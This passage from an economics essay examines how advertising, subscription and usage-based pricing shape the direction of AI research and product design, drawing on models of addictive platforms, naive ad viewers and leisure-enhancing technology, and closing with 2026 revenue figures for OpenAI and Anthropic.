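Here $f$ is the number of new patents in one field divided by the number in the other, and $n$ is the same ratio for accumulated patents. The term $z$ is the outside force that changes profits, such as ageing, and $a$ covers chance and fixed differences between countries and periods. The last term allows for a temporary reaction while $z$ is changing. If a 10% higher ratio of accumulated automation patents to other patents in a country raises the ratio of new patents by 2.3%, then $\delta$ is 0.23.

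In the long run both fields grow at the same rate, so the new patents have the same ratio as the old ones, and $f$ equals $n$. A permanent 1% rise in $z$ then changes $n$ by $\chi/(1-\delta)$ per cent. For automation, Acemoglu estimated $\chi$ at 0.87, which gives a long-run response of about 1.14%. When $z$ measures market size, the model also says that

$$\frac{\chi}{1-\delta}=\frac{\sigma-1}{1-\delta\sigma}$$

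and solving this for $\sigma$ gives 1.69. For health he used a version of the equation that treats each disease separately. For energy the second formula has an additional term, because fuel is an input and not a measure of how many customers there are.

He then combined the results with estimates of markups and harm to others to compare the best direction for innovation with the direction it takes in the market.

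| | Automation | Health | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes profits | Ageing workforce | Amount of illness | Fuel prices |
| Path dependence, $\delta$ | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$ | 1.69 | 1.10 | 2.73 |
| Long-run effect of a 1% rise | 1.14% more automation technology, relative to other technology | 0.11% more research on the disease | 1.89% less dirty technology, relative to clean |
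| Source of the distortion | Harm of 0.07 from automation | Markups of 0.46 on prevention and 1.70 on cures | Harm of 0.13 from dirty technology |
| Best ratio ÷ market ratio | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| The same, using ten-year periods | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.57 |

In health, the market's ratio of curative to preventive technology is more than twice the best one, even though research there barely responds to the amount of illness. This is because companies earn a much higher margin on cures than on prevention, which can skew technology badly even when researchers respond weakly. In energy, Acemoglu's estimate of the harm is modest because it counts only damage within the United States, but researchers respond so strongly that the gap between the market's ratio and the best one is almost as large.

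The long-run effects explain the contrast in the previous section, where doubling a field's relative workforce multiplied its relative technology by about 2.2 with the automation estimates ($2^{1.14}$) but by only 1.08 with the health estimates ($2^{0.11}$). If the market for engagement doubled and AI research responded as weakly as health research, the response might be too small for even a careful observer to notice.

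AI companies are probably closer to the firms that patent robots than to the researchers who write medical articles, many of whom work at universities and do not sell anything. But commercial research does not always respond strongly either. By Dubois and colleagues' estimate, doubling a drug market yields only about 17% more new drugs. The automation figure is also imprecise. If $\delta$ is correct and only $\chi$ is uncertain, the 95% range for the effect of doubling the market is about 1.3 to 3.8 times. No country's workforce aged nearly enough in five years to test a doubling directly.

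### How far to trust the distortions

Acemoglu asks readers to treat his results with "ample caution", and he is even less sure of the markups and harms than of $\sigma$ and $\delta$. His estimate of the harm from automation, for example, relies on the finding that people who lose a job typically earn about 15% less afterwards. He treats this drop as what workers lose beyond the value of their time, and combines it with an estimate of how many jobs robots replace. If only half of workers have that much to lose, the best ratio rises from 0.82 to 0.91 of the market ratio, and the loss to society falls from about 1% of consumption to 0.2%.

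Other reasonable choices change the results more. When Acemoglu restricted the automation data to rich countries and used five-year periods, the best ratio fell to 0.34 of the market ratio. In health, a few versions of the analysis gave ratios between 0.11 and 0.17. In energy, the results ranged from 0.37 to 0.74.

All of these numbers are below 1. For automation and energy, Acemoglu assumed equal markups and assigned the harm to automation and to dirty energy, so his formula had to give a ratio below 1, and the data determined only how far below. Those ratios are therefore not independent evidence that the market gets the direction of research wrong. Someone who assumed equal markups and harm from companion chatbots would likewise conclude, before looking at any data about AI, that there is too much research on engagement.

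The health result is more informative in this respect, because Acemoglu estimated the markups from companies' accounts. But he had no detailed data separating research on prevention from research on cures, so he measured how research moves between diseases and assumed that it moves between prevention and cure in the same way. That assumption could be wrong, since a scientist who studies heart disease might find it easier to switch from surgery to prevention than to switch to malaria. The markups are also rough, because one company's accounts can cover many products.

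Applying the method to AI would raise both problems. Companies rarely publish profit margins for particular kinds of chatbot use, and they do not report how many researchers work on engagement. Patents are a poor substitute, because a company can improve a model by changing its training data and rewards without patenting the change.

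## Which ways of charging for AI reward time spent, and which reward useful work?

Simple arithmetic shows what each way of charging rewards, even without companies' accounts. Suppose that an hour of conversation costs a company 10 cents in computing (all figures here are invented). With advertising, the company shows six ads in that hour and earns 5 cents from each. With a flat subscription, the user has already paid $20 for the month. With usage-based pricing, the customer pays 25 cents for the hour's text.

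| Way of charging | Extra revenue | Computing cost | Profit from one more hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 30 cents | 10 cents | 20 cents |
| Flat subscription | 0 | 10 cents | −10 cents |
| Usage-based pricing | 25 cents | 10 cents | 15 cents |

Advertising rewards time spent with the AI only if the ads earn more than the computing costs. If the company could sell only one ad an hour, it would lose 5 cents on every hour of use, and it might prefer that people who ask for poems used another service.

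A flat subscription rewards extra use only if it leads to renewals. A subscriber who pays $20 a month and uses the chatbot for 20 hours, at 10 cents an hour, costs the company $2 and leaves $18. One more hour is profitable if it raises the chance of renewal next month by more than about 0.56 percentage points (10 cents divided by $18). If people who renew typically stay for ten months, 0.06 points is enough. The company therefore has a reason to make the product useful, and also to make it flattering or hard to give up if that brings renewals. It has no reason to make an hour's work take two for someone who would renew anyway.

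Under usage-based pricing, if a model pads its work on a task to twice the length, the profit on that task rises from 15 cents to 30. Padding then lowers the company's total profit only if it loses more than half its tasks to competitors. Even customers who watch their bills may not be able to tell whether a long stretch of intermediate reasoning was necessary. A fixed price per finished task would reward speed instead, because every unnecessary hour would cost the company 10 cents. But it would also tempt the company to call a task finished too early.

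This arithmetic doesn't account for users' ability to leave, switch to a competitor or choose another plan. Economists have built several models of what companies do when users have those options.

### Competing for people's time

*Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) models free services that earn more the longer people use them and that choose how addictive to be. In the model, a more addictive service is less worth joining, but each extra minute on it is worth more to someone who has joined. A companion chatbot whose character turned cold after a missed day would fit this description. The user would be better off with a steadier companion, but once she has joined, the character's coldness gives her a stronger reason to log in each day.

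The user sees how addictive each service is, decides which ones to join, and then divides her time to maximise

$$\sum_k u(a_k,d_k)-C\Big(\sum_k a_k\Big)\qquad\text{with}\qquad \sum_k a_k\le A$$

Here $a_k$ is the time she spends on service $k$, $d_k$ is its addictiveness, $C$ is what she gives up by spending that time, and $A$ is the total time she has. A higher $d_k$ lowers the benefit $u$ but raises the gain from each extra minute.

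Ichihashi and Kim illustrate the model with $u=1-e^{-(a-d)}$ and a cost of 0.5 for each unit of time, which we can call an hour. A user with one service and no addictive features to contend with would choose to spend 0.69 hours on it. Solving the example for a user who has exactly that much time, and for one who has a full hour, gives these results:

| Time available | Competing services | Addictiveness | User's net benefit |
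|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 hours | One | 0 | 0.153 |
| 0.69 hours | Two | 0.090 | 0.107 |
| 1 hour | One | 0.307 | 0 |
| 1 hour | Two | 0.163 | 0.072 |

When the user has only 0.69 hours to spend, a monopolist already gets all of it, so it gains nothing by making its service worse and more addictive. Two competitors split that time, and each can take some from the other by becoming more addictive, so competition hurts the user. When she has a full hour, a monopolist raises addictiveness until she is about to quit. Competition then helps her, because she can drop a bad service and use the other one.

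In the table, a usage limit that cuts the available time from an hour to 0.69 hours makes the user better off in both markets, because the companies respond by making their services less addictive. She can't get this benefit by limiting her own use, since no company redesigns its product for one person. A limit on total time can remove addictiveness completely when there is a single service but not when several compete, although a separate limit for each service could.

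The analysis so far assumes that making a service more addictive costs the company nothing. If addictive features are expensive enough to develop, competition makes services more addictive however much time users have. The companies would then earn more if they all agreed to limit how addictive their services are.

If the companies charge a fixed price for joining and earn nothing from attention, they choose zero addictiveness, but that doesn't always leave users better off. In the 0.69-hour example with two services, if the user's time had no other use, her net benefit would be about 0.45 with free, somewhat addictive services and 0.41 with paid ones. When the services are addictive, a user who quits one gets more from spending the saved time on the other, so each company has to offer her more to keep her. The model has no renewals, so it leaves out a subscription business's incentive to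 make its product habit-forming.

How well this model fits AI depends on whether people use one service or several. In the model, competition makes services more addictive because people use several at once. If people could join only one, competing companies would choose zero addictiveness to attract users. Someone who relies on a single assistant for everything is close to that case, whereas a companion chatbot competes with games and video apps for people's time. Ichihashi and Kim also show that competition improves services when the features that hold attention also make the product better, as a tutor's well-chosen exercises might.

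### Users who overrate advertisements

Advertising can also make money by changing what people buy, regardless of how long they stay on a platform. In *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare*, Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2025) assume that each user spends a fixed amount of time on a platform. The platform decides how much of that time to fill with ads and whether to charge a subscription.

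In one of their illustrations, a product suits half of all users. An ad for it makes a good impression on 70% of the people it suits and on 30% of the people it doesn't. A careful user knows both figures. If the ad impresses her, the chance that the product suits her is

$$\frac{0.7\times0.5}{0.7\times0.5+0.3\times0.5}=0.7$$

If the ad doesn't impress a careful user, she puts the chance that the product suits her at 30%. She also knows that an ad for an unsuitable product looks good 30% of the time, but a naive user thinks this never happens. A good impression therefore makes the naive user certain that the product suits her, while a bad one lowers her estimate to 23%. Half of all users get a good impression, so seeing the ad leaves the careful users' average estimate at 50%, where it started, but raises the naive users' average to about 62%.

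Purchases in the model rise linearly with these estimates, so ads shown to careful users help them choose without increasing total sales. The extra sales all come from naive users, whom the platform shows so many ads that they are barely willing to stay. If the platform can also offer an ad-free subscription, it sells that to careful users. This option makes heavy advertising more likely, because the platform can then show naive users more ads without driving careful users away. OpenAI's ChatGPT has both ad-supported and ad-free plans.

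Careful users also lose, because extra demand from naive users leads the seller to raise the product's price for everyone. Acemoglu and colleagues find that both groups end up worse off than if the platform did not exist. This is partly because their monopoly platform charges subscribers the full value of its content, so subscribers gain nothing that could offset higher prices elsewhere. But the platform would sell subscriptions instead of advertising if everyone read the ads correctly. The more often ads impress people the product doesn't suit, the more likely the platform is to choose advertising. If it can also choose how misleading its ads are, it picks the version that naive users misjudge most.

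More competition doesn't solve the problem in this model. Two sellers with identical products would normally undercut each other until neither made a profit, but the ads lead different users to prefer different products, so both sellers can charge more. Two competing platforms drive subscription fees to zero and show naive users fewer ads than a monopolist would. But if the ads are informative enough to affect demand, neither platform stops showing them, because naive users think the ads help them and wouldn't switch to a competitor that showed fewer. Acemoglu and Johnson argue similarly in *The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising* that the harm would continue if Meta's Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram became separate companies with the same business model.

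In one extension of the model, naive users become careful after an ad leads them to buy an unsuitable product, so a platform that advertises heavily gradually loses its most profitable audience. Acemoglu and colleagues find that this makes advertising less attractive but doesn't reverse their conclusions if new users arrive fast enough. They point out that apps typically keep only about 5–8% of new users after thirty days. People who use an AI assistant for years would have more time to become careful.

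In the model, a flat tax on advertising revenue improves welfare if it is high enough. In the simplest version, the platform must choose between ads and subscriptions. Because the tax takes the same share of revenue however many ads the platform shows, it doesn't change the most profitable number of ads, and it helps only by making the platform switch to subscriptions. Suppose ads earn $12 per user and subscriptions would earn $9. A 10% tax leaves $10.80 from ads, so the platform keeps them and nothing changes for users. A tax above 25% leaves less than $9, so the platform switches.

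Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate what the tax rate should be. They show that a government could do better by taxing only advertising above a certain level and subsidising both the seller and the platform, because a moderate amount of advertising helps people choose.

### Advertising in chatbot answers

A chatbot company can decide separately for each question whether to include an ad. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, model a company whose free users may eventually subscribe. Ads make them more likely to leave, while good experiences with ad-free answers make them more likely to stay and pay. The company should show an ad when

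$$R\,P_{\text{ad}}+\beta\,(W_{\text{ad}}-W_{\text{free}})\ge0$$

$R$ is what the ad earns if the user engages with the answer, and $P_{\text{ad}}$ is the chance that she does. $W_{\text{ad}}$ and $W_{\text{free}}$ are the company's expected future earnings from her after each kind of answer, and $\beta$ discounts those earnings. The cost of computing the answer cancels because it is the same either way.

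Suppose an ad would earn 4 cents, the user has a 90% chance of engaging with the answer, and the ad would reduce her expected future value by 5 cents. The company would gain 3.6 cents now and, with $\beta=0.95$, lose 4.75 cents later, so it should leave the ad out. If she asks about mortgages and the ad would earn 40 cents, the company should show it.

Ads are least suitable for users who are close to subscribing. If one more ad-free answer would persuade someone to subscribe, the case for leaving the ad out is stronger when the subscription price or the cost of serving free users is higher, and weaker when subscribers cost more to serve. Zhang and colleagues also simulated 500 users over 20 periods. Showing ads with every answer brought in more money early on but reduced the number of users and subscribers. Never showing ads produced the most subscribers and the lowest early income. The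 most profitable policy showed ads some of the time.

Zhang and colleagues find that competition leads companies to show fewer ads, since users who dislike ads can switch to a competitor. This result depends partly on an assumption about how competition affects the long-run advantage of ad-free answers, and partly on the assumption that subscribers never leave for a competitor. If subscribers could leave as easily as free users, winning a subscriber would be worth less.

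Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, let the company also choose how capable a service each user gets. Capability can mean a better model, more computation for each answer or a larger usage allowance. If the company supplies capability $q$ with advertising intensity $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, the user gets useful capability of $q(1-\delta\alpha)$. The loss $\delta$ arises because sponsorship may distort recommendations, or because users trust the answers less and share less about themselves. The company's advertising revenue from that user is

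$$\lambda q\alpha+\bar r\left(\alpha-\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\right)$$

Part of a chatbot's ad revenue grows with its capability, because a chatbot that understands a request better can match it to a better ad. The rest does not depend on capability.

A company that sells only subscriptions gives nothing useful to the half of users who value capability least. It could serve them profitably on their own, but a good cheap plan would tempt its best customers to switch down. Advertising changes this calculation because better answers now earn money from advertisers too. In one of Ji and colleagues' examples, a full load of ads removes 60% of the service's usefulness ($\delta=0.6$, $\lambda=0.2$, $\bar r=0.15$). Their formulas then divide users as follows:

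| Users, ranked by how much they value capability | What they get when the company can use ads | Compared with subscriptions only |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 25% | Full ads and no useful service | No change |
| Next 42% | Full ads and a more capable service | Better off |
| Next 18% | Fewer ads and a less capable service | Worse off |
| Top 15% | No ads and the same service | Worse off because they pay more |

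Ads hurt users on the top plan even though that plan has none. They make the middle plans less useful, so top-plan users are less tempted to switch down and the company can charge them more. In this example, the person who values capability most pays about 5% more for the same service.

A limit on advertising can therefore help or hurt consumers. In a case from Ji and colleagues where a full ad load removes 90% of the service's usefulness, total consumer benefit is 0.032 with no limit, 0.042 under a complete ban and 0.049 when the limit on $\alpha$ is 0.78. A moderate limit makes the cheaper plans more useful, so the company has to offer its premium users a better deal to keep them. A stricter limit removes much of the company's reason to serve the lower half at all, and at some levels consumers do worse than under a ban.

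This example doesn't show that a moderate limit is best in general. When ads leave some users with no useful service, as in the table above, even a slight restriction reduces total consumer benefit compared with no limit. A regulator would also struggle to translate 0.78 into a rule about ads per conversation.

Cheaper computing improves the service for many users and reduces advertising in the middle plans. Advertising revenue can still rise, because the remaining ads appear beside better answers. In one numerical example, halving the cost of computing raised advertising revenue by about 3.6%.

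### Why the models disagree

Zhang and colleagues expect competition to reduce advertising, because each ad makes users in their model less likely to stay, so a company can win users by showing fewer ads. Acemoglu and colleagues expect heavy advertising to survive competition, because naive users in their model think the ads are informative and see little reason to leave.

In Ichihashi and Kim's model, competition can make users worse off even though they notice everything, because a company can make its service more absorbing at their expense. In Zhang and colleagues' model, the company doesn't have that option, and good answers are what build a habit.

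Ji and colleagues reach the most favourable conclusion about advertising, at least for people who would otherwise have no useful service. In their model, users know how much the ads worsen the answers, and no ad leads anyone to buy the wrong product. If chatbot ads misled people as they do in Acemoglu's model, some people who gain access to a better chatbot might lose more on their purchases than they gain from using it. Ji and colleagues also assume a monopoly, so their model can't show whether a competitor would offer premium users a better price.

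*The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) used a nine-year experiment on Facebook to rule out a median loss to users from ads above 10% of the value they place on Facebook. *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) argues that advertising is so common partly because users are more sensitive to monetary prices than to the number of ads. If chatbot users are similar, companies can show quite a lot of ads before people leave, which weakens the restraint in Zhang's model. The Facebook result doesn't show that ads are harmless, because people who overrate ads wouldn't report minding them either.

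Ads in a chatbot may bother people more than ads in a feed. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) reports that people prefer an ad-supported plan as a compromise between a free plan and a subscription, but that intrusive ads reduce their engagement. Ji and colleagues cite a survey of 1,000 American users of AI assistants in which 27% said advertising would make them less willing to use personalisation. People may not do what they say in a survey, especially if avoiding ads costs $20 a month.

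### Product design and research

All four models explain how a company designs and prices a product, but not which field its scientists work in. In Ji and colleagues' model, advertising can pay to give free users a stronger existing AI model or more computation, but it doesn't fund new inventions. Ichihashi and Kim's model comes closest to covering research because companies can pay to develop addictive features, but that spending doesn't take researchers away from other projects.

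## Can products paid for with attention draw research away from other inventions?

A company funded by advertising can reduce other kinds of invention in two ways. It can hire researchers who would otherwise have worked on something else, and it can make leisure so attractive that people, including researchers, work less. Acemoglu's two-technology model includes only the first effect. In *Leisure-Enhancing Technological Change* (2022), the economist Łukasz Rachel includes both in a model of the whole economy, though he had television and social media in mind rather than AI.

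### How free products affect the rest of the economy

Rachel's model economy contains ordinary companies, which sell goods, and platforms, which invent leisure products and give them away. Platforms can't charge for these products because an extra user costs them nothing and competitors can copy the products. They make money by selling users' attention to ordinary companies as advertising.

A company gains customers only if it advertises more than its competitors. They all end up buying the same amount of advertising, so they all pay for it and none gains customers. With Rachel's numbers, a new product earns its inventor about 4% less than it would in a world without advertising. The money goes to platforms, which spend it on inventing more leisure products.

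Platforms can't survive in a small economy. People have to like the free products enough to give up some work for them, and advertisers have to spend enough to cover the cost of inventing them. Both become easier as the economy grows, because there are more sales to compete for and more knowledge to build on. Rachel reduces these requirements to one condition, that the population exceeds a certain threshold.

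After that, people choose their working hours according to

$$h=\min\{1,\;kM^{-\zeta}\}$$

Here $h$ is the share of available time that people work, $M$ is the number of leisure products, and $k$ is the ratio of labour income to consumption, which is constant in the long run. $\zeta$ measures how strongly better leisure products draw people away from work. Rachel's value is about one third, so doubling the number of leisure products cuts working hours by about a fifth.

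Shorter hours slow down invention because Rachel assumes that new ideas get harder to find. Technology can then keep growing only if the total time spent on research keeps growing too. If $p$ is population growth and $\delta$ is path dependence, the long-run growth rate of ordinary technology is

$$g_{\text{before}}=\frac{p}{1-\delta}\qquad\qquad g_{\text{after}}=\frac{p}{1-\delta+\zeta}$$

before and after platforms appear. With population growth of 1% a year and $\delta=0.5$, the model gives these annual rates:

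| | Before platforms | Long after |
|---|---|---|
| Working hours per person | 0 | −0.4% |
| Total research time | 1% | 0.6% |
| Ordinary technology | 2% | 1.2% |
| Consumption per person | 2% | 0.8% |

The permanent slowdown comes entirely from the fall in working hours. When platforms hire researchers away from other companies, technology ends up at a lower level than it would have reached, but its long-run growth rate doesn't change.

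### How well the numbers hold up

Rachel assumes that platforms took off around 1950 with the spread of television in the United States. In the March 2022 version of the paper, platforms account for about half of the later slowdown in productivity growth, or one percentage point, and in the November version they account for 0.8 points. Producing the free content costs less than 1% of GDP in the model, but any number of people can use the same product, so a small industry can take up a great deal of people's time.

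The result depends heavily on how much of the fall in working hours is due to free products. In November Rachel chose $\zeta$ so that hours would fall by 0.4% a year, the actual long-run trend, so the model attributes the whole trend to free leisure products. *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men* (2020) provides some evidence for part of this, finding that better video games and recreational computing made American men in their twenties less willing to work. But Kopytov, Roussanov and Taschereau-Dumouchel find in *Cheap Thrills* (2023) that the falling price of recreation that people pay for can explain much of the decline in hours across rich countries. If free products caused only half of the decline, technology growth under Rachel's equations would be 1.6% rather than 1.2%.

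The numbers for researchers are less reliable. Rachel reports that ordinary research employs 4% of workers at first and 2.5% later, with platforms employing the other 1.5%. But with the same parameters, the paper's formulas give about 19% at first and 15% later, with about 1% at platforms. If the formulas are right, most people who leave ordinary research go into production rather than to platforms, because slower growth makes inventing less rewarding.

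The model also predicts that research as a whole should use a shrinking share of the economy's resources, but that share has risen for decades. Rachel acknowledges this and suggests that forces outside the model, such as globalisation, may be responsible.

### Are people worse off?

People in the model choose to work less because they enjoy the free products, but they can still end up worse off. Someone who cuts her hours decides that the leisure is worth her lost wages, without considering how her choice affects research. When everyone does this, there is less research, and everyone loses the inventions it would have produced.

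In the March version, Rachel concludes that this loss outweighs the benefit of the free products for a very long time. Leaving out the transition and setting $k$ to 1, the loss and gain in wellbeing after $t$ years are

$$\text{loss}=0.012\,t\qquad\qquad \text{gain}=e^{0.004t}-1$$

After 50 years the loss is 0.60, which means consumption is about 45% lower than it would have been. The gain from better leisure is 0.22, which makes up for a little over a third of the lost wellbeing. The gain starts to grow faster than the loss only after 275 years, and by these formulas people break even after about 475. Those dates are too distant to take literally, but the loss in the first century is large. However, Rachel finds that the gain would always be larger than the loss if productivity growth didn't depend on how much people worked.

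In the November version, Rachel no longer claims that people end up worse off, and instead compares the number of people inventing leisure products with the number a planner would choose, holding ordinary technology fixed. The market usually employs too few, because platforms care about advertising revenue, not how much users enjoy the product. It employs too many only if users barely value the products. In the model, a measure of that value would have to be between about 0.217, where the products are worth nothing to users, and 0.226.

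The two versions are compatible because the November comparison leaves out the lost growth that drove the March result. Rachel (2019) described both effects in *Leisure-enhancing technological change*, a summary of an early draft, and said it was unclear which was larger.

The November version also implies that subscriptions may not shift research away from leisure. If platforms could charge users directly, and neither they nor other companies had market power or advertising revenue, the market would employ the right number of people on leisure products. For most values of the parameters, that is more people than advertising pays for.

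### A model in which digital advertising helps

In *You Will*, Greenwood, Ma and Yorukoglu (2025) take a much more favourable view of advertising. Consumers in their model learn about prices only from the ads they see, so a shop can overcharge someone who hasn't seen a better offer. A television ad for an expensive watch also wastes money by reaching many people who can't afford it. Digital advertisers can target people with high enough incomes, so they waste less and compete more on price. The ads also pay for free media, as in Rachel's model.

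Greenwood and colleagues fit the model to American data and find that digital advertising raises welfare significantly. In the model, the market still provides too few free media products, as long as consumers value them, and too many untargeted ads. The best available taxes and subsidies would correct this, but would add much less to welfare than digital advertising does.

Better free products lead people to work less in this model too, and lower consumption cancels most of what they gain from the extra leisure. The main difference between the two models is how this affects invention. Greenwood and colleagues explain in a 2021 draft that their model is static and leaves out growth and the arrival of new products. Their model has no researchers for platforms to hire, and shorter hours can't slow technology in it.

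The disagreement about whether ads inform people matters less than the assumption about productivity growth. In Rachel's model, ads tell consumers nothing useful, but they don't waste resources either, because attention is a by-product of leisure that people would have had anyway. Free products are beneficial even in this model when productivity growth is fixed, so changing the growth assumption alone reverses the conclusion. Whether ads inform people does affect the incentive to invent, however. If ads help buyers discover a new product, they could increase what its inventor earns, whereas in Rachel's model they reduce it.

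Not every model that includes growth produces a slowdown. In *The Macroeconomics of Free Digital Services*, Aubouin and Ragot (2024) use a theory in which a larger economy develops more products but doesn't improve each of them any faster. In their model, more efficient large platforms increase the variety of goods and people's welfare but leave growth unchanged. Rachel's slowdown thus depends on the assumption that growth requires ever more research time, which economists still debate. Aubouin and Ragot also cite several models in which advertising displaces innovation and can reduce growth.

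### Chatbots that serve both work and leisure

Rachel counts time spent with a platform's products as time not worked. That is reasonable for television, but the same chatbot can help someone write a report at work and discuss her divorce at home. Suppose she uses it for six hours a week at work and four at home. Rachel cites an estimate that each minute online is associated with about 20 seconds less work. At that rate, the user's four hours at home would reduce her work time by 80 minutes, and the rest would replace television and other pastimes. Using the chatbot at work could easily save her more than 80 minutes.

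Workplace evidence doesn't fit Rachel's model neatly either. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed Korean workers and found that generative AI cut working time by 3.8%. Workers mostly spent the saved time on leisure during the working day, and the amount they saved had almost no relationship to changes in their output. They had more leisure, as in the model, but apparently didn't produce less. Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, link AI to longer working days, especially where it makes workers more productive or easier to monitor. Both studies cover AI used for work, so they can't show how companion chatbots affect working hours.

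This weakens Rachel's claim that time spent with a product reduces time spent on research. AI also weakens the next claim, that less research time slows growth, because the growth equation counts only human hours. An AI system that runs experiments or checks proofs adds to research without anyone working longer. Rachel's permanent slowdown and the March conclusion about welfare both rely on these two claims. They remain more plausible for a companion chatbot that people use only in the evening. A cheap subscription could reduce working hours as much as a free service with ads.

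Research on companion chatbots may also improve chatbots for work, but this doesn't weaken the argument in the same way. In a version of Rachel's model where leisure inventions and ordinary inventions each make the other easier, technology can reach a higher level, but its long-run growth rate still depends on how fast research time grows.

Platforms would still compete for researchers, no matter what people use the chatbot for. If advertisers pay for attention, platforms can afford to hire people to attract it. By the formulas in the November version, platforms would take about 4 of every 100 researchers if working hours and growth stayed the same. Technology would eventually be about 7% less advanced than without platforms, but it would grow as fast as before. That loss is substantial but much smaller than the loss from the full slowdown, which would leave technology about a third less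 advanced after 50 years.

Chatbots might not add much to this loss, because they could be competing for money that already goes to advertising. Greenwood and colleagues note that advertising has stayed at around 2% of American GDP since the Second World War, even as it moved from newspapers to television to the internet. If chatbot ads replace search ads, ordinary companies pay no more than before, and the extra researchers working on chatbots would come from other platforms rather than from medicine or engineering. AI research could still move toward holding attention, for instance if a company transferred people from its search engine to a companion chatbot. Other inventions would suffer more if chatbots increased total spending on advertising. In Rachel's model, spending rises when companies come to believe that ads are more effective, so it would matter whether chatbots sell things better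 than banner ads.

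## Where does AI revenue come from, and has research followed it?

OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their money from businesses and very little from advertising. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI was bringing in revenue at an annual rate of about $50 billion, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic took in $16.8 billion from July to September (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), or about $67 billion at an annual rate. Just before the holiday shopping season, ads in ChatGPT were bringing in about $2 billion a year, less than 2% of the two companies' combined total.

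### What businesses and consumers pay

Anthropic sells subscriptions and charges for usage, and it has never sold an ad. Citing the prospectus for the company's stock market listing, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* attributes more than 80% of revenue to businesses. The five largest customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026).

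Much of Anthropic's growth comes from programming. Claude Code, an agent that plans, writes and tests software, passed a run rate of $2.5 billion in February, and an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls it the biggest catalyst for that growth. Two months earlier, the whole company's run rate was $9 billion, according to *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026). Office workers who don't write code bring in much less revenue so far. They spend under $75 a month on average, according to the prospectus figures reported in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026).

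Businesses supplied more than half of OpenAI's revenue by the summer, according to Sacra, a private research firm. OpenAI told Forlini that its run rate from business customers doubled in the third quarter. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that total revenue grew by about 50% over roughly the same period. If businesses supplied half of the total at the start of that quarter, they supplied about two thirds by the end.

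The table below assumes that businesses supply only half of OpenAI's revenue and 80% of Anthropic's, so it probably understates their importance.

| Source | Annualized revenue | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, businesses | $54 billion | 46% |
| Anthropic, consumers | $13 billion | 11% |
| OpenAI, businesses | $25 billion | 21% |
| OpenAI, consumer subscriptions and other | $23 billion | 20% |
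| OpenAI, advertising | $2 billion | 2% |

The two companies' totals are not strictly comparable because they are calculated differently. Anthropic's is a quarter's revenue multiplied by four. OpenAI adds its income from active subscriptions to a projection of customers' usage over the year, according to Landymore. When a company is growing, the choice of method can change the total a lot. Sacra puts OpenAI's second-quarter revenue at $6.7 billion, or $27 billion a year, but its annualized revenue in July at $40 billion. If the $50 billion total for OpenAI is too high, advertising is a somewhat larger share of its income, but still a small one.

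Business revenue can also come from engagement and persuasion. A firm that runs companion chatbots on OpenAI's models is a business customer, and so is an advertising agency that uses Claude to write its campaigns.

### Where attention already pays

At Google and Meta, the proportions are reversed. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported $265 billion of advertising revenue for 2024, about three quarters of its total. Meta reported $161 billion, or 98% of its total. Very little of this came from chatbots, but both companies use AI to decide which posts, videos and ads people see.

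Not all of that money rewards engagement. About $198 billion of Google's ad revenue came from search and related services, where advertisers mostly pay for clicks and a good result may end the visit. YouTube's $36 billion in ad revenue depends more on how long people watch. Together, Meta and YouTube earned about $197 billion from ads in 2024, well above the current combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic.

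How much AI revenue comes from attention therefore depends on what counts as AI. Little of the revenue from chatbots and coding agents does, but if recommendation systems count too, attention has been one of the industry's largest sources of income for years.

Companion apps earn little by comparison. In August 2025, TechCrunch reported that Appfigures, which tracks app stores, estimated they would earn about $120 million that year. The estimate leaves out both people who use ChatGPT for company and Meta's characters, which help keep people on apps that carry ads.

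### How advertising in ChatGPT grew

OpenAI announced its plans for ads on January 16, 2026, two days after Google insisted it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app (Fortune, 2026). The ads appeared in February. Battelle (2026), in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, described them as harmless enough, a sponsored link with small graphics at the bottom of the chat. He compared this to how Google and Facebook started, and expected something much more sophisticated within a few years.

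Within two months, OpenAI's ad business had a run rate of more than $100 million from over 600 advertisers, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *OpenAI ad pilot surpasses $100M run rate within weeks of launch*. In May, OpenAI opened a self-service system so small firms could buy ads without an agency. By August 31, the run rate had reached $1 billion. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports tens of thousands of advertisers and more than 40 countries by then.

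In early December, the company's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said that the annualized run rate for ChatGPT ads had risen from $2 billion before the holidays to $3 billion after Cyber Monday. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) notes that Cyber Monday is an unusually strong day for advertising, so the higher figure may not last.

Actual revenue for 2026 will be much lower than any of the recent run rates. If we interpolate between the reported figures and generously assume that the Cyber Monday pace continues through December, the total is somewhat less than $1 billion. OpenAI's goal was $2.5 billion, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026).

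### What the advertisers pay for

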